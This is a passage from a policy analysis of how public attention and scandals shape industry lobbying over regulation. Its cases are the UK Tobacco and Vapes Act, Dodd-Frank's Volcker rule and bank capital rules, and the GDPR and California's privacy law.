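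*The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)* (Matthes, Legg and colleagues, 2025) examines 43 submissions on the original bill from companies and groups linked to the tobacco and nicotine industries. All four multinational tobacco companies opposed the generational ban and wanted an exemption for heated tobacco, and three proposed a minimum age of 21 instead. One trade association argued that New Zealand had changed course partly because of a flourishing black market. But none of New Zealand's three measures had yet taken effect, so they can't have created that market.

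The companies also threatened to sue and lobbied politicians directly and through other groups. But they ran no large public campaign like the one they ran against plain cigarette packets a decade earlier. Matthes and colleagues suggest this was because the ban was too popular and open opposition would have contradicted the companies' claims to be moving away from cigarettes. This fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics. The companies' main requests failed. The ban goes by date of birth instead of stopping at 21, and the government describes it as covering tobacco products generally.

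According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Under-18 sales ban extended to nicotine products and all vapes* (2026), the Act is coming into force in stages:

- Since 29 October 2026, shops may not sell nicotine-free vapes or nicotine pouches to anyone under 18. Vapes containing nicotine were already off limits to them.
- From 1 January 2027, nobody may sell tobacco, herbal smoking products or cigarette papers to people born on or after 1 January 2009.
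- The government intends to ban advertising and sponsorship from 1 June 2027.
- It has consulted on flavours, packaging, shop displays and vape-free places, but has not announced its decisions.

The undecided rules matter a great deal to companies that expect to sell fewer cigarettes and more vapes. Nixon (2026), who runs Philip Morris's business in Britain and Ireland, welcomed the Act as a step towards effective regulation. His article, *The crucial next stage of the Tobacco and Vapes Act*, appeared in a magazine for civil servants. The ban has had years of publicity, but the rules on flavours and displays will probably attract much less.

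The British ban survived because both main parties supported it in 2024 and Labour had a majority of its own. With both parties in favour, most voters could not have used that year's election to choose between keeping the ban and dropping it, so its survival does not show that British voters cared more about smoking than New Zealanders did. In New Zealand, National had also once been close to agreement with Labour, until it needed the votes of two smaller parties that disagreed.

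Britain also chose the easiest of New Zealand's three measures, the generational ban. It did not limit cigarettes to very low nicotine levels or stop most shops from selling them. The first people the Act affects are just turning 18, and no older smoker loses the right to buy. Smoking and tobacco tax receipts will therefore fall slowly. *New year, new smokefree future*, from the British charity Action on Smoking and Health, cites a projection that smoking among people aged 14 to 30 will fall from 11.2% in 2023 to almost nothing by 2050. A law that took effect faster would have done more good sooner, but would also have given the Treasury and existing smokers more reason to resist.

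### A safeguard that bypasses voters

If voters cannot be relied on to punish a government for siding with tobacco companies, another approach is to limit the companies' access to officials. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Its guidelines advise officials to meet the industry only when strictly necessary to regulate it, and to do so openly. They also advise governments against partnering with the industry, accepting its donations or giving it special tax breaks. The reasoning is that companies that depend on smoking for their profits should not help design the rules against it.

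The obligation applies "in accordance with national law", which gives each government a lot of discretion. New Zealand has no register of lobbyists. Its health ministry and customs service publish lists of their meetings with tobacco companies, but other departments don't. Ministers release diaries, but these leave out casual encounters and their staff's meetings. The health ministry's list shows no contact after 18 October 2023, which was before the coalition took office, so it gives no information about the repeal. Some politicians told a doctoral researcher that refusing to engage with the industry would be undemocratic. Shane Jones, a New Zealand First minister, reportedly said he would not give the treaty "one iota of attention".

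Companies are entitled to argue against laws that affect them, and the article leaves them free to do so in public. New Zealand's parliamentary committees still take submissions from the industry, and Britain's consultation asked respondents to declare any links to it. These declarations need to be checked. Matthes and colleagues found that one group denied any industry ties although it had received money directly from a multinational tobacco company.

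The Global Center for Good Governance in Tobacco Control's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025), published with the industry watchdog STOP, is meant to measure how well governments follow the article. For this edition, groups in each country answered 20 questions using public evidence from April 2023 to March 2025. Each answer scores up to 5, and a lower total means less interference. The index covers 100 countries. Of the 90 with an earlier score, 46 got worse, 34 improved and 10 stayed the same. New Zealand fell from 2nd place to 53rd, the steepest drop of any country (RNZ's *'Most deteriorated'*, 2025). Britain's score improved slightly, from 48 to 45 (Tobacco Tactics' *Launch of UK Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025*).

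Campaigners against the industry compile the index, and some of their scores are harsher than their evidence supports. New Zealand received the worst possible mark for accepting policies drafted by or with the industry, although the Cancer Society's chapter shows mainly that policies "appear to align" with what companies wanted. It also scored 5 on political donations because they are legal, although the society found none. The repeal lowered New Zealand's ranking, so the ranking is not independent evidence that the industry caused the repeal.

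Another problem is that the index relies on public evidence, so a country where no reporter investigates the industry's influence could look cleaner than it is. Much of the material on New Zealand came from RNZ's investigations. The index is more useful for identifying missing safeguards, such as a register of lobbyists, than for measuring how much influence the industry has.

Adding those safeguards requires politicians to act. In May 2025 Verrall proposed a bill to give Article 5.3 legal force in New Zealand and make tobacco lobbying more transparent. Because she was in opposition, the bill had to wait with other members' bills for a random draw. It had still not been drawn in August 2026.

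## Bank regulation after the 2008 crisis

Most voters understand smoking far better than banking, but after the 2008 financial crisis many were angry with banks. Mortgage-related investments had collapsed, unemployment was rising, and Congress had authorised $700 billion to rescue the financial system. In July 2010 President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, the broadest reform of American finance since the 1930s.

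The act left much of the rule-writing to agencies. *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (Krawiec, 2013) cites a count of 148 provisions that required agencies to write rules and 182 that allowed them to. Nearly three years after the signing, agencies had written only 38% of the 398 rules needed, according to Common Dreams' *Why Lobbyists Win* (2013). This makes the act a good test of the fifth step, that voters stay attentive long enough.

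### From crisis to law

Culpepper and Lee argue that the crisis alone would not have produced a strong law. In April 2010, nineteen months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, Republican senators were still holding up the bill with a filibuster, which blocks a bill unless 60 senators vote to end debate. On 27 April Senator Carl Levin, a Democrat, led an eleven-hour interrogation of executives from another investment bank, Goldman Sachs. His staff had found emails in which employees called an investment Goldman was selling to clients a "shitty deal". When Levin asked the chief financial officer, David Viniar, whether he felt anything when he heard that, Viniar replied, "I think that's very unfortunate to have on email."

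Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026) recounts that the filibuster collapsed almost overnight. In Culpepper and Lee's view, nobody in Congress had changed their mind about the bill, but opposing it had become politically riskier. Culpepper told the Niskanen Center that Republicans did not want to go on television and defend Goldman Sachs.

The timing fits this account well. Bean (2021) says more cautiously that the hearings "helped" break the filibuster, and she has some stake in that claim because she worked on the Senate investigation. Other events may also have contributed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had sued Goldman for fraud eleven days before the hearing, and Republicans said that Democrats had given them assurances about how the bill would treat failing banks. The House had already passed its own version in December 2009, so the scandal explains the Senate's sudden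 movement better than it explains why a law passed at all.

Despite the publicity, the Senate voted 61 to 33 nine days after the hearing against an amendment that would have forced some of the largest banks to shrink. Twenty-seven Democrats voted against it.

### What bank scandals do to opinion

In *Banklash* (2024), Culpepper, Jung and Lee tested whether news of bank scandals changes what people want done about banks. They surveyed people in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States three times during 2020. The second survey worked like the experiment on technology scandals described earlier, except that most of the articles were about a real scandal at a large bank, such as Wells Fargo's treatment of its customers. Everyone then answered six questions, such as whether bank executives who take excessive risks should face jail and whether the government should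 regulate bonuses.

Reading an article about a scandal raised support for regulation by 0.10 to 0.13 points on a five-point scale. Five versions of the article, including one about a victim and one about cosy relations between banks and regulators, had about the same effect. An article praising a bank had no significant effect.

These changes are small: an average rise of 0.10 is equivalent to one reader in ten moving up a point and the other nine not changing. In the third survey, which used different scandals, the average effect was only 0.06. Australia and France were the only countries with a statistically significant effect both times, and Switzerland, where people trust big banks more, had none either time. As in the technology experiment, people answered right away, so the results don't show whether the change would last through three years of rulemaking.

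In every country surveyed, at least 40% of people said they understood the important issues in banking only slightly well or not at all well. Culpepper and colleagues expected this to make opinions easier to change, because people have fewer fixed views on an unfamiliar subject. But it also makes it hard for people to judge whether an agency has written a good rule.

### The Volcker rule

Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, wanted to stop banks from trading for their own profit (proprietary trading) and from investing in hedge funds and private equity funds. Obama's officials resisted at first because they thought the danger came from a firm's size and its links to other firms. Meanwhile, the public was learning about lavish bonuses at firms that taxpayers had rescued. On 19 January 2010, Scott Brown, a Republican, won the Massachusetts Senate seat that Ted Kennedy had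 held for decades. Two days later, Obama appeared with Volcker and endorsed his rule. Krawiec reports that most observers thought the two events were connected.

Brown's election had helped to get the rule into the bill, but Democrats then needed his vote to pass the act. He reportedly used it to weaken the rule with an exception that lets banks put up to 3% of their core capital into hedge funds and private equity funds, which suited State Street, a bank in his state.

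The ban on trading had a bigger gap. It covered trades made mainly for resale in the "near term", but Congress did not say how long that was, and it allowed nine exceptions. One was for market-making, in which a bank keeps a stock of bonds or shares so that clients can buy and sell whenever they like. Suppose a bank buys bonds from a client on Monday and sells them at a profit on Thursday. The trade is legal if the bank bought the bonds to serve its clients, but banned if it was betting that the price would rise. The difference is mostly the trader's motive, so the two trades look the same from outside.

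Banks began closing the desks that openly did proprietary trading, but those desks had brought in only about 3% of the banks' revenue. The rule's effect would depend mostly on how the agencies distinguished legal trades from banned ones in the rest of the bank.

Krawiec studied the fifteen months between the signing of the Dodd-Frank Act and the agencies' first proposed rule, in October 2011. Outsiders can rarely see who talks to an agency at this stage, but the agencies had begun to publish logs of their meetings about the act.

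| Who met the agencies about the Volcker rule | Contacts |
|---|---|
| Banks and other financial firms | 351 |
| Law firms acting for the industry | 35 |
| Industry trade associations, lobbyists and advisers | 32 |
| Public interest, labour and research groups | 19 |
| The rule's Senate sponsors, Volcker, and their staffs | 12 |

The industry had 93% of the contacts. JPMorgan Chase alone had 27, almost as many as the 31 for everyone on the other side combined. (These figures count each firm at a joint meeting separately, so there were fewer meetings than contacts.) Goldman's chief executive also met the head of the SEC without any other firm present, while nearly all the public interest groups' contacts were at group meetings.

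Those groups got little help from wealthy potential allies. Hedge funds compete with banks' trading desks, but they argued for a narrow rule because they wanted banks to keep investing in them. Large investors, the clients whom a bank might trade against, mostly did not take part.

### Seven thousand copies of one letter

In the autumn of 2010, a new council of financial regulators asked for comments on how to apply the Volcker rule. It received about 8,000 letters, far more than the handful that most rules attract. But 7,316 of the letters, or 91%, were versions of one form letter that three campaign groups had given their members.

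The form letter urged the regulators to put the rule into effect promptly and close any loopholes. The regulators already knew that Congress wanted a ban. They needed a way to recognise a banned trade, which the letter did not provide. A later one, reprinted in Fortune's *Volcker Rule comments* (2012), demanded "swift, automatic penalties for violations" and did not help with that either. The letters that people wrote themselves averaged 86 words and were mostly furious. One consisted of the single word "regulate", and another, which warned the banks not to "screw joe the plummer", gave Krawiec her title.

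The longest letter, from a trade association for securities firms, ran to 19,500 words. Industry letters generally cited statutes and court cases and often included data. Krawiec found that they also repeated one another's arguments a good deal, so they gave regulators less information than their volume suggests. But a regulator could copy a definition from one of them into a draft.

Detailed letters also have a legal advantage once an agency has published a proposed rule, because the agency must then answer significant objections or risk having a court strike down the rule. A company that might sue therefore has good reason to set out its case in a letter, whereas the agency need answer the points in a thousand identical letters only once. Another law professor, Erik Gerding, added in a comment on Krawiec's *The Sausage Making of Financial Reform, II* (2011) that challenging a rule in court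 is usually easier than challenging an agency for doing too little. He expected opponents of the Volcker rule to write substantive letters and supporters to try to embarrass regulators into acting.

Supporters could write detailed letters too. In February 2012 seven members of Occupy the SEC, an offshoot of the Occupy Wall Street protests, sent the agencies 325 pages on loopholes in the proposed rule. Antilla (2012) counts it among the longest and most detailed of some 16,000 letters. In Truthout's *An Interview With Occupy the SEC About Their Volcker Rule Comment Letter*, one member said that a slight majority of the group worked or had worked in finance. The agencies cited the letter many times when they explained their final rule. So a group without much money could get the agencies to consider its arguments if its members knew the subject, but few experts will do that much work unpaid.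 Demos' *Wall Street's Backlash Against Reform* quotes a news report that banks, meanwhile, were recommending consultants and law firms to help their clients write letters.

### What changed in the text

The final rule of December 2013 was stricter than the proposal on hedging, which means making trades that offset the risk of others. If contacts with the agencies had decided the outcome, the rule should have been weaker. In 2012, JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion on trades in London that it had described as hedges for its overall portfolio, which the proposal would have allowed. The loss was front-page news, and the agencies tightened the wording. Other changes helped the banks, such as more freedom to trade foreign government debt, which foreign governments had also asked for.

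| | Short-term trades | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| **Act, 2010** | Bans trades for resale in the "near term", without defining it | Allows hedges of specific risks |
| **Proposal, 2011** | Presumes that positions held for 60 days or less are covered | Allows hedging across a whole portfolio |
| **Final rule, 2013** | Keeps a 60-day presumption | A hedge must demonstrably reduce specific, identifiable risks |
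| **Revision, 2019** | Drops it, and presumes that positions held for 60 days or more are not short-term | Banks need not show that a hedge demonstrably reduces the risk |

The 2019 revision attracted far less public attention than the London losses had. In 2020 the agencies also relaxed the limits on investing in funds. This sequence suggests that rules get stricter when a scandal renews public interest and looser when that interest fades. However, a new administration took office in 2017, and its appointees wanted lighter regulation anyway.

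### How much influence does industry have?

Jotwell, a site where law professors review one another's work, places Krawiec's article among a growing number of studies that find rulemaking biased towards regulated firms. Krawiec is more careful, since she measured attempts to influence the rule and left the question of whether they succeeded to later work.

In a ProMarket interview, the law professor James Kwak quotes Gary Gensler, who ran the agency that regulates derivatives, as saying that 95% of his meetings were with banks and industry associations. Yet Gensler was one of the toughest regulators of the period, so frequent meetings with industry don't by themselves show capture. Kwak's mortgage example is better evidence. Congress exempted "qualified" mortgages from some of the new requirements, and Kwak says that after lobbying, regulators defined the term so broadly that it covered about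 95% of all mortgages. Even so, he thinks policy as a whole moved modestly against the industry after the crisis.

In *Failure to Capture*, Scheffler argues that existing research provides little evidence about how often businesses get the rules they want. He studied a 2015 rule on railway tank cars in detail and found several limits on what business could achieve. He concludes that companies have nothing close to systematic control of rulemaking.

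The argument is a useful corrective to studies that count meetings, but one rule cannot show what is typical, especially one that followed a series of fiery oil-train derailments, including one that killed 47 people in Quebec. The case may show only that business has less influence after a well-publicised disaster. In 2018, when the public was paying less attention, the government repealed the rule's requirement for advanced brakes, which the railways had opposed.

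Engstrom, another sceptic, thinks in *Corralling Capture* that scholars may have been looking for capture in the wrong place. Rulemaking is slow and fairly public, and interest groups can warn Congress if an agency is about to favour an industry. He worries more about small decisions that few outsiders see, such as whether to enforce a rule against a particular firm. Bank supervision consists largely of such decisions.

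Some people kept watching after the law passed. Levin and his fellow sponsor Jeff Merkley stayed in touch with the agencies, and Americans for Financial Reform, one of the groups behind the form letter, had its own meeting with the SEC. Krawiec cites Susan Webb Yackee's finding that interest groups have less influence on a rule when Congress pays it more attention. Culpepper and colleagues interpret research by Nicholas Ziegler and John Woolley on the politics after Dodd-Frank as support for the idea that reformers can use public demand to advance stricter proposals. They also credit Lisa Kastner with pointing to the importance of public opinion, though they think scholars have mostly kept it in the background. If this is right, most voters can stop paying attention as long as a few informed groups keep watching and officials believe those groups could rouse the public again.

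### The 2018 rollback and Silicon Valley Bank

In May 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced Dodd-Frank's stricter standards from $50 billion to $250 billion. The Senate passed the bill 67 to 31, with 17 votes in favour from the Democratic side. Supporters presented it largely as relief for community banks. It did help them, but it also helped banks with $200 billion in assets, which are not community banks in any ordinary sense. As with the tobacco bills, voters heard about the attractive part and needed to know the asset thresholds to see who else benefited.

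Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had asked Congress in 2015 to raise the limit, benefited from the change. By the end of 2022 it had about $209 billion in assets. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. In March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion in one day, and the bank failed.

It is unclear whether the old rules would have saved Silicon Valley Bank. The Federal Reserve's review blamed the bank's managers first and then its own supervisors, who had seen problems but been slow to act. The review also found that looser standards and gentler supervision after 2018 had made things worse. This gives some support to Engstrom's worry about decisions that outsiders cannot see.

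Culpepper told the Niskanen Center that he expects a scandal to bring a burst of regulation, which business then slowly weakens. He thinks scandals counter business power only temporarily.

### The fight over bank capital

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank gave regulators a new argument for raising capital requirements, and in July 2023 they proposed to do so. They had been working for years to put Basel III, an international agreement, into American rules. Their plan would have raised requirements by 16% overall for the affected banks.

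This time the industry appealed directly to the public. Banks' trade associations bought television advertisements, some of them during American football games, warning that the plan would make mortgages and small-business loans more expensive. German banks had used much the same argument against European capital rules. Some civil rights groups also worried about the effect on mortgages for people without large deposits. Few viewers probably had an opinion on bank capital before the advertisements, and supporters of higher requirements had no comparable budget.

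In 2024 the Federal Reserve retreated to a weaker version of the plan, which would have raised requirements by 9% for the largest banks. Biden was still president, so the later change of government cannot explain the retreat. The advertisements may have contributed, but so may disagreement among the Federal Reserve's governors, some of whom had opposed the plan from the start. Many of the advertisements ran in Washington, which suggests that they were aimed at officials at least as much as voters.

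In March 2026, three years after the failure that had prompted calls for stricter rules, the agencies under the Trump administration withdrew the 2023 plan and proposed looser rules. R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* welcomes the new proposals. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Looser Basel capital rules don't mean a windfall for bank shareholders*, expects banks' capital burden to fall.

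A lower capital requirement is not in itself evidence of capture. More capital makes bank failures less likely but may make loans more expensive, and economists disagree about the best level. Americans had also elected a president who promised less regulation. But very few can have chosen him for his views on bank capital, so issue bundling left his appointees largely free to set capital requirements as they wished.

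The Federal Reserve has also changed its yearly stress tests, in which it estimates how much large banks would lose in a severe recession and uses the results to set their capital requirements. On 30 September 2026, its board voted 6 to 1 to average the results over two years and to invite comments each year on the hypothetical recession and the models (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Federal Reserve (2026) says this increases transparency and public accountability. Anyone may comment, but the Volcker letters suggest that banks will supply most of the detailed comments on the loss models.

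The Federal Reserve is also working on the size limits that trigger stricter rules. Banks hope that regulators will tie these limits to economic growth, according to Bautzer (2026), in *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman*. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argues that a fixed limit catches more banks as prices rise, even if they have become no riskier. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), she told Congress on 1 December 2026 that the new capital rules would be final "shortly", but she gave no date.

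## Data protection after Snowden and Cambridge Analytica

Data protection law governs how companies and public bodies may collect and use information about people. It is nearly as technical as bank capital rules, but two scandals put it on front pages. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents about mass surveillance. In March 2018 reporters revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Both times a strict proposal was already under way: the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2013 and a Californian ballot measure in 2018.

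### Lobbying before June 2013

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the GDPR in January 2012 to replace a 1995 directive. Under the proposal, companies would need people's explicit consent for many uses of their data and could be fined up to 2% of worldwide turnover for violations. The rules would also cover foreign firms that served Europeans.

The draft had already lost a clause that would have stopped American authorities from simply ordering companies to hand over Europeans' data. The Financial Times article *Washington pushed EU to dilute data protection* reports that the Commission dropped the clause after repeated visits from senior Obama administration officials. Most commissioners opposed it anyway, partly because they hoped for trade talks with the United States.

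The European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers meet, then had to agree on a text. *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation* (Rossi, 2018) describes how technology companies hired political insiders to lobby them. Erika Mann, who had sat in the Parliament for 15 years, led Facebook's team. Members proposed thousands of amendments, and privacy activists rated about 3,100 of them. By their count, 1,263 would have weakened privacy, 943 would have strengthened it, and the rest were neutral.

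Some members had copied lobbyists' wording almost exactly. Five of them proposed the American Chamber of Commerce's definition of "pseudonymous data", meaning data in which a code replaces a person's name. Companies wanted looser rules for such data, but data linked to an advertising code can reveal a great deal about someone without naming them. *The Politics of Datafication* (Hildén, 2019) reports that members on the left copied from digital rights groups in the same way. The copying shows that members relied on outsiders for drafting, but it does not by itself show capture.

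By June 2013 Viviane Reding, the commissioner in charge and the reform's main sponsor, was defending the 1995 directive that the reform was supposed to improve on. She said on 6 June that she would accept nothing weaker than that directive.

### Why attention hurt foreign firms most

The next day Europeans read that the NSA was obtaining data from Google, Facebook, Microsoft and other American companies. Rossi counted articles in leading newspapers in the EU's five largest countries and found that coverage of internet privacy tripled. In October the Parliament's civil liberties committee approved a stricter text almost unanimously. In March 2014, two months before the European elections, the full Parliament backed it with 621 votes in favour and about ten against.

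In *The MNC‐Coalition Paradox*, Kalyanpur and Newman (2019) explain that money, expertise and political contacts helped American firms when few people were watching, but became evidence of foreign interference once the public was paying attention. In a shorter article, *The GDPR transforms privacy rights for everyone*, they add that European companies suffered too, because people saw them as allies of the American ones. Jan Philipp Albrecht, the Green member who steered the law through the Parliament, could discredit an amendment by pointing out who wanted it.

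This mechanism depends on the companies being foreign. An American senator who listens to Google may look too close to business, but nobody can accuse him of serving another country. The GDPR is therefore a rather favourable test case for the argument that public attention restrains industry.

The public was also angry about government surveillance, which the law barely touched. John Higgins, who ran the trade association DigitalEurope, complained that Reding was confusing commercial data protection with government spying. He was defending his members, but he had a point, since the GDPR does not govern intelligence agencies. The Parliament restored the clause on foreign orders even though, as EUobserver noted in *US spy scandal prompts redraft of EU data bill*, it would not stop an operation like the NSA's. In *The Questionable Legality and Practicality of the EU’s Proposed “Anti-FISA” Clause*,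 Svanberg objected that the clause would swamp data protection authorities with requests to approve transfers and conflict with an existing treaty on criminal investigations.

Other researchers give Snowden less of the credit. Moulonguet's study of how the Parliament reached its position emphasises the roles of Albrecht and the civil liberties committee. Laurer and Seidl (2020), in *Regulating the European Data-Driven Economy*, find that data protection advocates inside the Commission had shaped the proposal well before the leaks, and that the leaks then saved it from being watered down. Business was also divided. According to Atikcan, finance and retail firms had the most reason to oppose the law, but a more varied group of firms outnumbered them. These accounts are compatible, because the leaks helped people who already had a bill, a committee and some business support.

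### What survived in the final law

The Council was much less affected by the leaks. Hildén compared the successive drafts with lobbyists' position papers and found that, where the Parliament and the Council disagreed, the Council usually won.

| | Commission, 2012 | Parliament, 2014 | Final law, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximum fine** | 2% of turnover or €1 million | 5% or €100 million | 4% or €20 million |
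| **Consent** | Explicit | Explicit | Unambiguous; explicit for sensitive data |
| **Reporting a data breach to regulators** | Within 24 hours | Without undue delay | Within 72 hours, unless a risk is unlikely |
| **Foreign orders for data** | No clause | Need a treaty and a regulator's approval | Need a treaty or another legal ground for the transfer |
| **Pseudonymous data** | No separate category | Lighter duties in some cases | No separate category |

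The larger fines were the clearest lasting gain. The last row is an exception to the general pattern. Even after the leaks, the Parliament gave companies part of what they wanted on pseudonymous data, but the final law removed that concession.

Voters could look up how their representative in the Parliament had voted, but they could not easily find out what their justice minister had argued in the Council. Activists had to obtain 11,000 pages of classified documents to learn that. So the first step, that voters notice what officials do, held for the Parliament and mostly failed for the Council. Hildén's comparison shows that ministers agreed with business more often than the Parliament did, though it can't show that lobbying was the reason. Some governments wanted exceptions for their own police, researchers and public registers.

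Rossi's claim that Snowden saved the GDPR is right about the Parliament but only partly right about the law. Still, the final text was much stricter than the 1995 directive, and in June 2013 Reding had hoped only to keep the directive's level of protection.

### A ballot measure in California

Cambridge Analytica, which worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, got its data from a personality quiz on Facebook. About 270,000 people installed the quiz. Facebook at the time let apps collect information about users' friends, so the quiz gathered data on up to 87 million people. The academic who built the quiz passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, against Facebook's rules. Facebook found out in 2015 and did not tell the people affected.

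When the Cambridge Analytica story broke in March 2018, Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, was already collecting signatures for a privacy measure. *The Unlikely Activists Who Took On Silicon Valley* (Confessore, 2018) traces his interest to a dinner party where he asked a Google engineer whether he should worry about what the company knew about him. His measure would let Californians see what personal data a company held about them, stop the company from selling it, and sue over violations.

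According to CalMatters' *How did California's new law come about?*, technology companies put up $1 million to fight California's privacy initiative before deciding they did not want to campaign publicly against privacy. Facebook pulled out of the opposition campaign in April, but lobbying continued in private, as The Intercept's *Google and Facebook Are Quietly Fighting California's Privacy Rights Initiative, Emails Reveal* (2018) reported that June.

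Mactaggart (2018) told the US Senate that he had gathered 629,000 signatures for a privacy ballot measure that needed 366,000. The measure qualified for the November ballot on 25 June. Robert Hertzberg, a state senator, had proposed that the legislature pass a similar bill, AB 375, if Mactaggart withdrew the measure. On 28 June, the deadline for withdrawal, the Assembly passed the bill 73–0 and the Senate 36–0 (LegiScan, *CA AB375*, 2018), and the governor signed it into law as the California Consumer Privacy Act.

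The deal gave the companies two advantages. People could sue only over data breaches, and the state attorney general would enforce everything else (IAPP's *Will CaCPA's originators regret their deal with the CA Legislature?*). The legislature could also amend the act by a simple majority, whereas the measure set a 70% threshold, which Hertzberg thought would give "the other party all the power" (Packet Storm's *The Fight Over The Fight For California's Privacy Future*).

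### The scandal and the ballot threat

The scandal and the ballot measure are hard to separate as causes of this law. CalMatters reports that legislators let a privacy bill stall in 2017 under pressure from technology companies. By June 2018, both public attention and the companies' alternatives had changed.

An invented example helps separate the effects of the ballot measure and the scandal. Suppose the measure would cost the industry 10 units and the bill only 4. With no measure on the ballot, killing the bill costs nothing, so the industry kills it. If there is a measure with a 30% chance of passing, killing the bill costs 0.3 × 10 = 3 units on average, which is less than 4, so the industry still kills it. If a scandal raises the chance to 80%, the average cost rises to 8 units, and the industry should let the bill through. In this example, the bill needs both the measure and the scandal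 to get through.

This also explains why nobody voted no. Companies that would normally have asked legislators to block the bill now preferred it to the alternative, so it could pass without a no vote even if some legislators did not fear angry voters. "Everyone who could have blocked it didn't," Mactaggart said afterwards, as quoted in IAPP's *The quick and involved work behind CaCPA*.

A ballot measure also avoids issue bundling, because people vote on privacy alone. This makes the third step much easier.

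Later events suggest that a ballot measure can succeed with less public attention. Companies spent 2019 lobbying to weaken the act before it took effect, so Mactaggart wrote a second measure, Proposition 24. It set up a privacy agency and allowed only amendments that further its privacy aims. About 56% of voters approved it in November 2020, when the pandemic and a presidential election dominated the news. But Mactaggart could spend millions of dollars of his own money, which most people with a good idea for a regulation cannot do.

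### Congress without a deadline

Senators and representatives questioned Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, about the Cambridge Analytica scandal during two days of live televised hearings in April 2018. Congress still has not passed a general privacy law.

An earlier attempt to pass a privacy bill, after Snowden, had failed. In Culpepper's account for the Niskanen Center, the Obama administration took so long over the bill that it missed its chance, and then consulted the technology companies so thoroughly that little of the bill remained. Privacy advocates disliked it because it amounted to self-regulation, and the companies did not want a bill at all. The administration was also badly placed to lead public anger over surveillance, since the NSA answered to it.

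In 2022 a House committee approved a much stronger bill by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. One obstacle was opposition from Californian politicians, who objected because the bill would have preempted most state privacy laws. A successor bill failed in 2024. The lack of a ballot threat is only one of several differences between Congress and California's legislature, which has no filibuster and was controlled by one party. But when a company blocks a bill in Congress, the existing law stays in place, and outsiders can't collect signatures to put a replacement on the ballot.

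Companies have meanwhile worked in state legislatures, where there is less public attention. Culpepper says Amazon wrote Virginia's privacy law and gave it to a legislator to introduce. Twenty states now have privacy laws, and by his account California's is by far the strongest. The weaker laws help the industry even if they change little in California, because Congress may one day model a federal law on one of them.

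### Ireland as Europe's regulator

The GDPR gives a company that operates across the EU one lead regulator, in the country of its main European establishment. Nearly everyone supported this "one-stop shop" during the drafting. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead regulator for Google, Meta (Facebook's parent company), Apple, Microsoft and TikTok.

Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy activist, complained to the Irish regulator about Facebook in 2011 and again after the Snowden leaks. When the regulator rejected the later complaint, he went to court, and in 2015 the EU's top court struck down the agreement under which companies had been sending Europeans' data to the United States.

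On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, Schrems's organisation noyb filed complaints about how Google, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp obtained consent. The French regulator handled the Google complaint and fined the company €50 million within eight months. The other three went to Ireland, which announced its decisions in January 2023, more than four and a half years after the complaints were filed. France could decide alone while Ireland had to consult the other regulators, so the comparison is not quite fair, but the delay was typical of those critics complained about. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties calculated in 2021 that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland were unresolved, and the European Parliament asked the Commission to take legal action against Ireland.

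Ireland's regulator defends its record by pointing to its fines, which total about €4 billion, more than those of all other European regulators combined. However, the companies have appealed against many of these fines, and most of the money remains unpaid. The regulator also says complicated cases take time, particularly when the company is certain to sue. Some of the largest fines did not originate with Ireland, because other national regulators can object to a draft decision, and a board of all the regulators then settles the dispute.

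| Case | Fine Ireland proposed | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's privacy information, 2021 | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook's personalised advertising, 2023 | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Facebook's transfers of data to the US, 2023 | None | €1.2 billion |

Ireland depends heavily on the companies it regulates. Corporation tax supplies more than a quarter of the state's tax revenue. In recent years about ten companies have paid over half of all corporation tax, and American technology firms are thought to be among them. When the European Commission ordered Ireland in 2016 to collect €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple, the Irish government challenged the order in court and lost in 2024. Hildén cites press reports that Enda Kenny, the prime minister while the EU was negotiating the GDPR, had a close relationship with Facebook's Sheryl Sandberg. In 2025 the government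 appointed Niamh Sweeney, a former Facebook lobbyist, as one of its three data protection commissioners.

This is reason for suspicion, but it does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test. The regulator is legally independent, its initial budget was tiny for its task, and nobody has shown that a company caused the delays or the low proposals. The table does show that Ireland was more lenient than its peers in three important cases.

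Most Europeans could not use an election to change how Ireland regulated Facebook. A German has no vote there, and an Irish voter may reasonably care more about jobs and tax revenue. The system's design therefore rules out the fourth step, that voters can reach the officials who decide. The board corrected the Irish decisions, and its members had the files, the expertise and the legal power to insist. The EU has also adopted deadlines for cross-border cases, generally up to 15 months, which will apply from April 2027.

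### The proposals to simplify the GDPR

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to loosen the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Its most important change was to the definition of personal data, which would cover information held by a company only if that company had reasonable means of identifying the person. Many companies that hold coded data could have treated it as outside the law, which is more than lobbyists had asked for in 2013 when they sought a separate category for pseudonymous data. The Commission presented the package as a way to cut costs and help European firms compete.

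This time the Council resisted. Its draft, leaked in early 2026, removed the new definition, according to LaCasse's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* says that member states also restored some stricter safeguards. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the changes in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The draft was only an opening position for negotiations with the Parliament.

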